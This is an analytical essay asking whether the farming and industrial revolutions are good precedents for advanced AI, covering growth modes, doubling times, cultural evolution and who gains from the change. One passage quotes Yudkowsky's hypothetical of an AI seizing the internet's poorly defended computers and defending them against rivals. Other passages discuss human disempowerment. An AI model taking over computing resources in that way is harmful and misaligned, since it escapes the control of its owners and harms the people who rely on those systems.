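# Are the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions Good Analogies for Advanced AI?

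## The two transitions and what people infer from them about AI

The agricultural revolution was the change from hunting and gathering to farming, which began about 10,000 years ago. The Industrial Revolution was the change from handwork and muscle power to machines, fuel and factories, which began in Britain in the eighteenth century. Both changed how most people lived, and the world economy grew much faster after each than before. Since the late 1990s, some economists and forecasters have treated them as the closest precedents for advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people are now paid for, including research. They reason that if new ways of living and working have twice sped up growth, AI might do so again, and that the earlier cases may help predict how quickly it would happen and who would gain or lose. Critics reply that people did the inventing and adopting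 both times, so we can learn little from either case about a technology that replaces human thinking.

### Farming and industry

Before farming, people lived by hunting, fishing and gathering wild plants, mostly in small bands that moved with the food. Robin Hanson, the George Mason University economist who did most to bring the comparison into AI forecasting, traces this way of life back roughly two million years in *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. By his figures, the population grew over that time from about 10,000 protohumans to about 4 million modern humans.

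Around 10,000 years ago, some of those people began to settle and grow their food. The best-known early centre is the Fertile Crescent, an arc from the eastern Mediterranean coast through southern Turkey to Iraq and western Iran, where villagers grew wheat and barley and kept sheep and goats. People in China, Mexico and several other places began farming independently, growing rice, millet or maize. A field of grain fed far more people than the same area of wild land. Still, farming spread slowly. It reached Britain only around 4000 BC, thousands of years after the first Near Eastern harvests, and people in the Arctic and most of Australia were still foraging in modern times.

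Farming increased the population long before people became rich. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) points out that new productive abilities mostly led to larger populations, while consumption per head stayed near subsistence. Nobody recorded the output of the ancient world, so for the figures below, economic historians estimate it from population, assuming that the average person consumed about the same small amount throughout.

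The Industrial Revolution broke that link. In the second half of the eighteenth century, British manufacturers began to gather workers in factories and spin cotton on machines, powered first by water and then by coal-fired steam engines. Belgium, France, Germany and the United States followed within decades, Japan in the late nineteenth century, and much of Asia and Africa only in the twentieth. This time incomes rose along with population. In the United States, output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, according to David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). At that rate, it doubles about every 41 years.

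### Doubling times

Researchers usually compare such different periods by doubling time, the time an economy or population takes to double at its current growth rate. In Hanson's figures, the foraging population grew from 10,000 to 4 million over two million years. That 400-fold increase is a little over eight and a half doublings, or an average of one about every 230,000 years, which Hanson rounds to a quarter of a million.

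He calls a long period of roughly steady growth a growth mode, and he counts three in human history. The table gives his 2008 figures and the yearly rates calculated from his doubling times.

| Growth mode | Began | Doubling time | Growth per year | Doublings by 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 2 million years ago | about 250,000 years | 0.0003% | 9 |
| Farming | about 10,000 years ago | about 900 years | 0.08% | 7 |
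| Industry | within the past few centuries | about 15 years | 4.7% | 10 |

By these figures, farmers multiplied about 250 times as fast as foragers, and the industrial economy has grown about 60 times as fast as the farming one. Seven doublings of 900 years cover only 6,300 years, well short of 10,000 years. That fits Hanson's earlier paper, in which farming began to outweigh foraging in the world economy only around 4800 BC, long after people first farmed.

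These numbers are rough. Roodman has world output doubling between 2000 and 2019, which implies growth of about 3.7% a year rather than 4.7%. At the other end of the table, a couple of population estimates cover nearly two million years. Holden Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* treats only the industrial jump as undisputed, and describes growth after the arrival of agriculture as "probably faster" than before, and perhaps chaotic. If his caution is justified, the agricultural acceleration is likely but less well established than the industrial one.

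### Judging a new case by old ones

Suppose a couple wants to know how long their new kitchen will take. They could list the jobs, such as moving the wiring and fitting the cupboards, estimate a time for each and add them up to get four weeks. Or they could ask ten neighbours how long their kitchens took and learn that most took about nine weeks. Psychologists call the first method an inside view, a forecast based on how the case itself works, and the second an outside view, a forecast based on how similar cases went. The neighbours' kitchens are the reference class, the past cases that the couple considers similar enough to theirs. The outside view tends to be more accurate for kitchens because people who list the steps forget to allow for things going wrong. Roodman cites Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists behind the distinction, for the finding that forecasts improve when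 people add an outside view to their inside one.

The two methods give different forecasts for the world economy. On the inside view, as Roodman sets it out, world growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less during this century, because population growth is slowing and poor countries grow more slowly once they catch up with rich ones. Someone who takes the outside view looks at the whole record, in which the growth rate has changed enormously. Hanson applied that method to AI in a blog post, *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), where "singularity" means a sudden move to a much faster growth mode. He complained that most people writing on the subject imagine in detail how such an event might unfold, and that errors accumulate quickly in such reasoning.

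An outside view predicts an event from the record of similar events, so it depends on which events count as similar. With AI, that choice of reference class can decide the answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and Robin Hanson's main opponent on these questions, gives an example in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. One commenter dismissed the singularity by classing it with "beliefs in coming of a new world", which had an alleged success rate of zero. Hanson classed it with the farming and industrial revolutions and concluded that another such transition was due. Yudkowsky calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". In reply, Hanson accepted that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, but said that his case had never rested on that one projection. He wanted to know how well tested the concepts behind a comparison were. That seems the right question, and it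 means that a defence of the farming-and-industry class has to show what the cases have in common, not just call the comparison an outside view.

### How the comparison entered AI forecasting

Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends*, sent to a mailing list on 5 June 1998, said that world history looked like a sequence of growth modes and that a faster one might arrive within 50 years or so. He put its doubling time at between one month and four years. In the growth-modes paper, which he drafted that September and revised in 2000, he fitted curves to two million years of estimated output and preferred a figure of around two weeks. The abstract of the final version says the data "weakly" suggest a new doubling time "measured in days, not years". Roodman, writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), credits Hanson as the first to study economic output, and not just population,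 over so long a span.

Past growth rates can suggest that another jump may come and how large it might be, but not what would cause it. Hanson made a separate argument that the cause could be AI. In the same month as the first draft, he announced a model, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), in which machines that can replace human workers raise growth rates tenfold or more. His IEEE Spectrum article explains the intuition. Farming, mining, energy and transport each make up a small share of a rich economy, so even a huge advance in one of them would add little to the total. But about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, and people's time and attention are scarce in every industry. A technology that replaced human labour would therefore affect enough of the economy to cause a jump like those that came with farming and industry. The forecast combines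 an outside view about the size of the jump with an inside view about its cause, and a reader can find one convincing without the other.

The published forecast was also stronger than Hanson intended. The article opens with his expectation of an upheaval "more dramatic" than the two revolutions. Hanson told his blog readers that this was a bit too bold and that in his last draft he had written only that an upheaval "just as dramatic" might follow.

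In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the matter over several weeks of blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly. The debate remains the most direct attack on the comparison. Hanson returned to the theme in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), about a future economy run by "ems", computer copies of individual human brains. He describes a pattern in the earlier transitions, in which those who took up the new way of life quickly displaced and dominated those who kept to the old one.

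By then the comparison also served as a yardstick for AI's impact. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI", the focus of Open Philanthropy's grants in this field, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Accepting this definition doesn't require believing that such AI will follow the course of the earlier transitions. Open Philanthropy later reported that most newcomers misunderstood the definition, perhaps because people often use the phrase "4th industrial revolution" for much smaller changes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that it was far from obvious what would count as "comparable".

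Economists who mention the Industrial Revolution may mean something even more modest. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) model AI as the latest form of an automation process more than 200 years old. In their model, AI is part of the industrial era, at least at first, whereas Hanson's machines would end that era.

### Four claims in one analogy

People who invoke the two revolutions may be claiming any of four things about AI, and the evidence for each is different.

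The growth claim is that AI could raise the growth rate as much as farming and industry did. Hanson extrapolates from past jumps, which multiplied the rate by 60 to 250. He suggests the next jump might do the same, making the world economy double every week to every month. His arithmetic is a little loose, because starting from a doubling time of 15 years, those multipliers give new doubling times of about three weeks to three months. The shorter times are closer to those in his earlier paper, where the industrial mode is still speeding up toward a doubling time of about six years. Either range implies extraordinary growth, since an economy that doubled every month would be 4,096 times as large after a year.

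The speed claim is that the past transitions show how quickly an AI transition would unfold. Farming took a few millennia to take over and industry a few centuries, so one might expect AI to need many decades at least. Hanson instead compares each transition with the time the economy had previously needed to double. Farming took over in millennia, when the doubling time had been a quarter of a million years, and industry in centuries, when it had been 900 years. The economy now doubles in about 15 years, so by this measure the next transition should take a few years at most. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) he suggests about five. Two cases are too few to show whether calendar time or doubling time is the better guide.

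One can accept the growth claim and doubt the speed claim. Hanson came close to doing so in a June 1998 article, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* He argued that very rapid growth was possible in principle, but that the world takes a long time to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer, and that the accumulation of many technologies might bring fast growth in about a century and a half. Hal Finney (2004), who had read both lines of work, asked on a mailing list how they fitted together. The 2008 argument about labour can serve as a partial answer, since the 1998 article left room for a technology that improved nearly every kind of investment at once.

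One inference is that AI's gains, like those of farming and industry, will spread to many parties and not stay with one. Hanson points out in *Outside View of Singularity* that Britain, which started the Industrial Revolution, did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe, and he expects only moderate inequality from the next transition. A commenter on the post accepted that the change would be large, and expected AI to take most of the economy out of human hands, but rejected the claim that the gains would spread. Rivals could examine a plough or a loom and work out how to build one, but they have much less to examine when a company keeps its AI's code on its own server.

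The final claim, about displacement, is that the fate of foragers, farmers and craftsmen shows what will happen to people who live by the old ways. Someone can accept the spread claim without accepting this one. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likens AI to the Industrial Revolution and predicts wide benefits after a turbulent start, but it also predicts that AI will take over tasks rather than whole jobs, with people moving into work that needs judgement and oversight. Most workers would then keep a place as the gains spread.

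Displacement can also happen without a change of growth mode. According to Hanson, the car lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands and raised that of machinists and designers. It ended the saddle makers' way of life, but on his account the car, like the great majority of inventions, left the basic growth rate unchanged. The loss of their trade therefore could not have shown whether the economy was entering a new growth mode.

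## The argument that farming and industry won as copied practices

The growth figures show that farming and industry took over, but not why. One explanation, borrowed from the theory of evolution, treats each as a heritable practice, a way of doing things that people pass on by teaching or imitation, with variations that affect how well it spreads. If that explains both takeovers, it may apply to AI too, because companies copy software and working methods from each other, and some versions make their users richer than others do.

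The argument starts from differences in how people do things. One village gathers wild barley while the next sows it. Children and neighbours learn these habits, so a difference between two villages can last for generations. Some habits give a village an advantage. A village that sows can feed more children and send more men into a fight, so over time a growing share of people sow, although nobody planned it.

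Learning is essential because it lets each success build on earlier ones. In the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate, Yudkowsky illustrates this with the stars of the early universe. Some burned longer or brighter than others, but none passed on its characteristics to later stars. Farmers, however, could keep seed from their best plants and teach their children to do the same.

Foragers can become a tiny share of humanity without disappearing. If farmers multiply and foragers don't, the foragers' share will shrink even if none of them are harmed. Farmers crowd foragers out only where both groups want the same land. Farmers had little use for the Arctic, which helps explain why people there were still foraging in modern times.

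### Three routes

Charles Darwin made a version of this argument in *The Descent of Man*, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* quotes. He wrote that if one clever member of a tribe invented a new snare or weapon, the others would copy it out of self-interest. If the invention was important, "the tribe would increase in number, spread, and supplant other tribes", and the larger tribe would also be more likely to produce more inventors.

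In Darwin's story, a practice can spread in three ways. It spreads by migration when its users have more surviving children, who move and take it with them. It spreads by imitation when other people learn it. Its users can also conquer or expel their neighbours and continue the practice on the land they take.

In all three cases, an archaeologist may find wheat in a valley where people used to hunt. But if the hunters learned to farm, their great-grandchildren still live in the valley, probably in larger numbers. If farmers multiplied around them, their great-grandchildren are a small minority there. If farmers drove them out, they have lost the valley. So the fact that farming won supports neither the spread claim nor the displacement claim. To judge either claim, we need to know how much each route contributed.

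The routes can even work against each other. In nineteenth-century Italy, the average number of children per woman fell from about five to about two. Luigi Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, two founders of the modern theory of cultural evolution, argued in 1981 that the preference for small families spread because women learned it from their peers and from older women other than their mothers. If daughters had learned only from their mothers, large families would have remained the norm, since mothers of large families have more daughters to teach. A practice can therefore spread by imitation even if it leaves its users with fewer children, and universal adoption does not prove that a practice benefited the people who adopted it.

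### How long a takeover takes

If the users of a practice increase faster than non-users by a rate of s a year, the ratio of users to non-users grows as e^(st), where t is the number of years. For users to go from 1% of the population to 50%, that ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 1, which takes ln(99)/s years, or about 4.6/s. That is about 4,600 years with an advantage of 0.1% a year, and about 230 years with an advantage of 2%.

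Going from 50% to 99% takes as long as going from 1% to 50%. A practice that starts with 0.01% of the population takes only about twice as long to reach 50% as one that starts with 1%, even though its starting share is 100 times smaller.

The table applies the formula to Hanson's doubling times, and adds a hypothetical AI economy that doubles every month.

| New growth mode | Its doubling time | Time from 1% to 50% | Doubling time of the mode it replaces |
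|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 900 years | about 6,000 years | 250,000 years |
| Industry | 15 years | about 100 years | 900 years |
| Hypothetical AI economy | 1 month | about 7 months | 15 years |

Hanson forecast a fast AI transition because each earlier transition took less time than the old economy needed to double. That pattern seems to add little, because it mostly follows from how much faster the new economies grew. A practice that starts at 1% of the economy will reach half within one doubling of the old economy if it grows more than about eight times as fast, and Hanson's jumps were of 60 times or more. Someone who doubts that AI will multiply the growth rate by 60 therefore has no reason to expect a transition on Hanson's schedule.

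By Hanson's own dates, farming started to outweigh foraging roughly 3,200 years after it began, which is sooner than the formula allows. To overtake foraging that soon at the farming mode's average growth rate, farmers would have needed to start with about 8% of the world economy. Perhaps the first farmers multiplied faster than later ones, while good land was plentiful, or perhaps many foragers took up farming.

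Even a little imitation makes farming spread much faster. Suppose that the farming population grows only 0.1% a year faster than the foraging population, but that where half of the people farm, one in 400 of the remaining foragers switches each year, and proportionately fewer where farmers are rarer. The switching adds 0.5% a year to s, so farming goes from 1% to 50% in about 770 years instead of 4,600. But the first farmers' own descendants gain much less than they would without imitation. Over those 770 years they grow from 1% of the population to only about 2%, and nearly all the farmers at the end descend from foragers who switched.

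The formula assumes a steady advantage, but real practices rarely have one. Good land runs out, and an army can take a valley in one season, so the figures are only a rough guide to whether a takeover needs decades or millennia.

### Copying with errors

Natural selection works on genes partly because cells copy them very accurately. People copy each other much less accurately, and some critics doubt that a practice can survive enough copying for selection to work on it. Most of their objections are to the "meme", Richard Dawkins's term for a unit of culture copied from mind to mind as a gene is copied from body to body.

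The anthropologist Dan Sperber argues that much of what looks like copying isn't. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you eat a slice of my Victoria sponge and then bake one yourself, using much the same recipe. You already knew how to make a sponge and mine reminded you, so you didn't work out the recipe from the taste. The philosopher William Wimsatt adds that an idea may come from one teacher in one case and from a whole community in another, so nobody can trace its descent as a geneticist traces a gene. Adam Kuper, another anthropologist, objects that culture does not come in separate pieces, since an idea about God makes sense only alongside the rest of a religion.

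Farming partly supports Kuper. Someone who starts to grow wheat must also stay near the field, store the grain and agree with the neighbours on who owns the harvest. Farming spread as a bundle of habits, which people changed as they adopted them.

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who developed the most widely respected theory of cultural evolution, can accept much of this. Their theory requires only a population in which successful practices tend to last, not a cultural gene. They argue that people copy selectively, for example by copying whoever is doing well, because it is easier to see who is successful than why. Henrich and James Broesch found that in Fiji, people known for growing yams well were also the ones others asked for advice on fishing.

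Another habit is conformism. If 70% of people eat with chopsticks, a learner who copies someone at random has a 70% chance of learning to use chopsticks, and a conformist learner has a higher chance. In Henrich and Boyd's 2002 model, individuals often misjudge what others are doing, but conformism pulls them back towards the majority. The next generation as a whole ends up close to the last one, although no learner copied anyone exactly. This inheritance is still less reliable than genetic inheritance, but Henrich and Boyd argue that selection among practices can tolerate more error because it is stronger than selection among genes.

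The philosopher Tim Lewens doubts that the evidence for conformism is as good as its defenders think. If they are right, conformism also poses a problem for the argument, because it favors whatever is already common. When 1% of people farm, a conformist learner has less than a 1% chance of copying them. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman similarly found in their work on Italy that small families could replace large ones only if women were inclined to adopt that preference when few people around them held it. A new practice probably spreads more slowly at first than the formula implies, unless its benefits are easy to see.

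People in farming and industry often corrected copying mistakes because the mistakes gave bad results. A farmer who misunderstood his neighbour's methods got a poor harvest, and a manufacturer who built a spinning machine badly got thread that broke, so both had a reason to go back and look again. Inaccurate copying is therefore less of a problem for this argument than for one about cakes or religions.

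Critics also worry that the evolutionary account is empty. Saying that farming spread because it was "fitter" only repeats that it spread, unless we can name the advantage. Farming's advantage was more food from the same land, and industry's was cheaper cloth. Anyone who extends the argument to AI also has to name the advantage and say who gets it.

### How far ahead the first users get

Hanson's *History of Transition Inequality* (2008) compares how well the founding groups did in successive transitions. When life became multicellular, a single lineage, probably tiny at first, soon accounted for a huge share of life's activity on Earth. Everyone alive today seems to descend from a few thousand early humans at most. The first farmers had a smaller advantage. By Hanson's figures, invading farmers supplied only 20–50% of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali, because the locals learned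 to farm quickly enough to survive. (Ancient DNA has since pointed to a larger share for the incomers in much of Europe.)

Hanson estimated that the founders of industry gained the least. Western Europe had about 18% of the world's population in 1500. He thought it unlikely that more than half of the people alive in 2008 descended from those Western Europeans, so he put their gain at less than a factor of 2.5. Dividing half by 18% actually gives about 2.8, but the factor is small either way.

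Counting descendants makes the decline look steeper than it was. As industrial countries grew rich, their people had fewer children, much like the Italian women, so most of their advantage was in wealth. Hanson accepts that Western Europeans gained more in GDP than in descendants, and one of his readers objected that the relevant inequalities are in power. In both GDP and power, the early industrial countries got much further ahead of the rest of the world than his factor of 2.5 suggests.

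In *Outside View of Singularity*, posted the next day, Hanson offered three reasons why first users might gain less each time. The first is that the economy now doubles in fewer human generations. Assuming 25-year generations, a doubling took 10,000 generations among foragers and 36 among farmers, and takes less than one today. If a head start lasts for a fixed fraction of a doubling, the leaders have had less and less time to outbreed everyone else. The second is that people have become better at sharing information, so a new insight can spread without its holders displacing anyone. The third is that groups that depend on trade with each other find it harder to displace one another.

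During the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate that November, he extended this into a list of 15 factors that affect how far the best of several competing firms will outdo the rest. A firm is more likely to get far ahead if competitors start with very different resources, if each win makes the next one easier, or if the quality of the product depends on a few crucial choices. The gap will be smaller if firms need each other's products, or if each can find its own niche. Leaks of information also narrow the gap, because rivals can copy the leader. Shared standards narrow it too, because a rival who builds things in the same way can understand and use leaked information. Hanson thought that leakier information, helped by shared standards, was the main reason why farming and industry produced much less unequal outcomes than the origin of life did. The first living things could not leak information to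 others because, as Yudkowsky put it in the same debate, they had no outside partners with whom to share or trade improvements.

Hanson's example of a leader who did not get ahead is Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer best known for inventing the mouse. Engelbart proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better computer tools, use those to build still better ones, and so on. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Others took up his ideas, which are now part of ordinary office life. Hanson concludes that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that such insights usually come from a large community of builders and users, which no single team can match.

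Yudkowsky agreed with the factors on the list and added several of his own. He paid most attention to how differently the competitors are designed, how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work, and how much each win makes the next one easier. He thought these factors allowed human brains to take over while Engelbart's team could not.

Hanson later went further and argued that copying caused the transitions, as well as explaining their milder inequality. *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022) argues that each great jump in growth came from a better way to spread innovations rather than a better way to create them. For farming, he suggests that denser and more settled populations joined separate regions into one network of travel, trade and conquest. For industry, he guesses that the cause was science, meaning networks of experts who shared techniques over long distances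 in mathematics and Latin. He is less sure of these two than of the older cases. One reader objected that copying and creating are hard to separate, since people introduce small variations whenever they copy. If Hanson is right, sowing and steam power mattered less than the networks through which people learned about them and other innovations.

### The practice and its carrier

A carrier is whoever or whatever holds a practice and uses it. In the farming and industrial transitions, the carriers were people. A forager who learned to farm ate some of the harvest, and a Belgian who learned to run a spinning mill kept some of the profit. Imitation spread the gains along with the practice, so leaked information tended to make the outcome more equal.

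An AI system could be both the practice and its carrier. A program that can do everything an accountant does, for example, holds the know-how and also does the work. When a second company copies the program, nobody there learns accountancy, and the accountants it used to employ may have to leave. Fewer people may then earn a living from the practice even though it has spread. A reader of Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity* made much the same point, describing AI as a new population of non-human entities, with "computers for minds and databases for genomes".

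In some ways the evolutionary argument fits AI better than it fits farming. A copy of a program normally has exactly one parent and is identical to it, so Sperber's and Wimsatt's objections hardly apply to the software, although they still apply to how people use it. Migration and imitation also become almost the same thing, because copying a program both passes on the skill and adds a worker. That worker needs a computer and electricity but no childhood or apprenticeship.

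That kind of speed undermines one of Hanson's reasons for expecting mild inequality. He noted that this reason depends on how long a generation lasts. If a program can be copied in minutes, even a one-month doubling time has room for thousands of generations, and a short head start might be enough to outnumber everyone else.

Computers are also harder to share than designs. In a comment in the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate, Yudkowsky pointed out that many people can use a good design at once, unless patents prevent it. By contrast, he said, an AI that took over the internet's poorly defended computers might then defend them against other AIs. A rival who obtained the leader's code would still need computers to run it, so leaks would help competitors who already had them much more than anyone else.

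One answer is that AI systems are not carriers. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models should be seen as a new cultural technology, not primarily as intelligent agents. They say the models let people use information that others have gathered, and compare them with earlier technologies such as pictures. On this view people remain the carriers, and AI helps them learn from each other. That would make AI a better way to spread innovations, which is what Hanson thinks caused the earlier jumps in growth. But he also lists language, writing and electronic computing as inventions that seemed likely to change the growth rate and did not when they appeared. If large models belong with those, AI could still help innovations spread, but there would be less reason to expect it to raise the growth rate.

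The answer also describes large models as they were in early 2025, whereas advanced AI would by definition do most of the mental work that people are now paid for. It is hard to see how people could remain the only carriers of practices they no longer perform.

Another answer is that AI could be a carrier and still have owners. Seed wheat and sheep reproduce themselves, and farming could not have spread without them, but farmers ate the bread and mutton. In the same way, people could own AI systems and live on what they produce. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) doubts that ownership would be enough, citing the Industrial Revolution. Until then, capital had mostly been farmland worked by tenants. Industry changed what counted as capital, and the old owners' control weakened. The essay argues that many of the same causes are present today.

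That precedent is a warning, but not a close match. The landowners lost ground to other people, such as mill owners, and neither case involved property that could run the business better than its owner. Even if ownership held, gains would reach people through it rather than through imitation. A forager could become a farmer by watching his neighbours, but people can't acquire shares in an AI company that way.

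Hanson's recent answer, in *AI is Acceleration*, is that our AI issues are "really just future issues". He expects competition to reshape human culture eventually in any case, and thinks strong selection for AIs that work for subsistence wages could make this happen sooner. So he seems willing to treat AIs as carriers subject to selection, but does not think this makes them different from whatever else the future would have brought. This supports the evolutionary argument but not the hopeful conclusion about sharing, because selection could favour cheap, productive AIs whether or not most people gained.

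He also has doubts about the fit. *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* returns to the brain copies of *The Age of Em*, his most detailed picture of an economy in which software does the work. He still finds the scenario plausible. His main doubt is that its fast growth would not come from a better way to spread innovations, which would make it substantially different from every earlier transition on his list.

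## What long-run growth figures show

In his forecasts, Hanson assumes that economic history divides into separate growth modes. The main rival account is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, so that farming and industry are parts of one long acceleration. Researchers have fitted both kinds of curve to much the same figures. The choice affects how much we can learn about AI from the two revolutions, because a single accelerating curve contains no separate transitions to compare with one caused by AI.

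### The figures

For his growth-modes paper, Hanson used a series of world output that the economic historian Brad DeLong compiled in 1998. DeLong multiplied existing estimates of world population by an estimate of output per person. Hanson replaced the population figures from before 10,000 BC with newer ones, and measured output by the number of people it could support at subsistence. His series has 54 points covering two million years, but only two fall before 10,000 BC.

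In *WEEK 2*, a page for his graduate course in economic history, DeLong (2026) describes the longest-run figures as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses".

Roodman found more specific problems with DeLong's estimates. DeLong took the relation between income and population growth in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when people were escaping from subsistence, and used it to estimate incomes in ancient times, when nearly everyone lived at subsistence. By his estimates, output per person rose from $404 to $494 between AD 1 and AD 1000. The economist Angus Maddison, whose figures most researchers rely on, estimated that it fell from $467 to $453.

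Hanson's two oldest population figures are also weak. The figure of 10,000 people two million years ago comes from genetic evidence, which indicates the size of the group that modern people descend from. Many more people may have been alive. The next figure, half a million people in about 750,000 BC, seems to contain an error. It is based on an assumed density of 0.28 people per square kilometre over 34.5 million square kilometres, which gives nearly 10 million people.

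### Hanson's curves

Suppose someone has £1,000 in an account that pays 1% a year and £1 in another that pays 10%. For the first few decades, the total grows at little more than 1%. After about 81 years the small account catches up, and the total is then growing at about 5.5%, halfway between the two rates. Thirty years later it is growing at more than 9%, even though the rate on each account has stayed the same.

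Hanson modelled world output as a sum of modes that each grow at a constant rate. With four modes, the curve missed the data by an average of 1.8%. The best simple hyperbola missed by 10%, and it would have reached infinity in 2004. But one of the four modes, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no known way of life and seemed only to smooth the change from farming to industry.

He therefore tried a version with three modes and adjustable transitions. He combined the old mode's output, x, and the new mode's output, y, as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a) instead of adding them. Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function. If a is 1, it is the simple sum. If a is below 1, the modes are complements, because more output from one makes extra output from the other more valuable. If a is above 1, they are substitutes, because more output from one makes extra output from the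 other less valuable.

The value of a also determines how sharp the transition is. The economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, with weights in the ratio x^a to y^a. When the new mode is twice as large as the old one, its growth rate gets twice as much weight in a simple sum, where a is 1. It gets more than five times as much if a is 2.4, and only 7% more if a is 0.094.

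| | Sum of four modes | CES version with three modes |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Doubling time of farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Doubling time of unnamed mode | 58 years | none |
| Doubling time of industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Farming becomes the largest mode | 4700 BC | 4856 BC |
| Industry becomes the largest mode | 1903 | 2020 |
| Value of a for farming | 1 (fixed) | 2.4 |
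| Value of a for industry | 1 (fixed) | 0.094 |
| Average error | 1.8% | 1.7% |

On these estimates, farming substituted for foraging, and industry complemented farming. Hanson finds this reasonable because farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labour, while better farming freed workers for industry and industry gave farmers better technology.

Under the earlier formula, a new practice takes 4.6/s years to go from 1% to 50%, where s is its growth advantage. In the CES version, the new mode's weight takes 4.6/(as) years to rise from 1% to 50%. This shortens the transition to farming from about 6,000 years in a simple sum to about 2,500, and lengthens the transition to industry from about 40 years to about 450. A high value of a would therefore explain how farming overtook foraging sooner than its growth rate alone allowed, but it would not show whether foragers learned to farm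 or farmers took their land.

This finding might apply to AI, since an AI economy that competed with human workers for the same jobs would resemble farming more than industry, and so might take over more abruptly. But each value of a comes from one transition, and the one for industry is hard to interpret. In the model, industry becomes the larger mode only in 2020, when farming was already a small part of the world economy. Hanson points out that the "old" mode must therefore include much of what we normally call industry. He suggests that the new mode may be science, because the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double.

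Growth is also still speeding up in the CES version. Its fitted values imply that the world economy should have grown by more than 5% a year between 2000 and 2019, but it grew by about 3.7% a year according to Roodman's figures. Hanson preferred this version to the simple sum, but the simple sum has described recent growth better.

### From past modes to the next one

Hanson then assumed that the next jump would be about as large as previous ones. In the CES version, the doubling time halved 7.9 times between foraging and farming and 7.2 times between farming and industry. He added a third case, the growth of animal brains before humans appeared. The largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, and it takes 7.3 halvings to get from there to foraging's doubling time. Halving industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by the same number of steps in each case gives a new doubling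 time of 1.3, 2.3 or 2.1 weeks, respectively.

Hanson called this a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". Much of the precision comes from the choice of curve. The sum of four modes fits the data almost as well, and with it the same method gives 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The longest of these is about 160 times the shortest figure from the CES version.

The estimated dates for the end of the industrial mode vary as well. In the CES version, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996 if it had lasted for as many doublings of world output as foraging or farming did, and it will end in 2072 if it lasts for as many as brain growth did. Counting doublings of the mode's own output instead gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson also checked what his curves would have predicted from data up to 1900. The sum of four modes predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual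 37-fold. The CES version predicted only 22-fold because it put the transition to industry in about 2060, although it got nearly the same doubling time for industry as with the full data. Hanson concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable than those of growth rates.

That makes the forecast hard to test. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, complained that "within a century or so" is not much of a prediction, because most of Hanson's readers would be dead before a takeoff in 2130 proved him right.

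Hanson suggests that the economy hasn't already grown this fast because a new mode may need an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology before it can work at all. In that case, the new mode could exist on a small scale long before it affected total growth. In one of his illustrations, a mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks starts to have a noticeable effect in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

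### When the industrial mode might end

Ege Erdil, a forecaster, used Hanson's figures in 2022 to put probabilities on the timing. He measured each mode's length by how many times world output doubled. Foraging lasted for 8.9 doublings and farming for 7.5, and industry has lasted for about 10 so far. Two modes ended over those 26.4 doublings, or about one every 13.

Erdil's main model assumes that a mode has the same chance of ending in each doubling, however long it has lasted. Call that rate λ. If we knew λ, the chance that the industrial mode would outlast t more doublings would be e^(−λt). We don't, so he started from a standard prior for an unknown rate, proportional to 1/λ, which favours no particular order of magnitude. The two completed modes and the unfinished one turn this into a distribution proportional to λe^(−26.4λ). Averaging e^(−λt) over that distribution gives

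P(the mode outlasts t more doublings) = (26.4 / (26.4 + t))²

For two more doublings, this is (26.4/28.4)², or about 86%. Erdil took a doubling to last about 20 years, so the chance that the mode ends within 40 years is about 14%. That chance rises to about 29% within five doublings and reaches 50% only after about 11, more than two centuries from now.

He also tried a Pareto distribution, a heavy-tailed distribution in which some modes last far longer than others. In that model, a mode that has already lasted a long time will probably last much longer. With the same three counts, the chance that the industrial mode ends within two doublings falls to about 5%, and the mode has an even chance of lasting another 175 or so doublings. By then the economy would be about 5 × 10^52 times as large as now. Erdil preferred the exponential model because the heavy-tailed one gives too much weight to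 growth that may be physically impossible.

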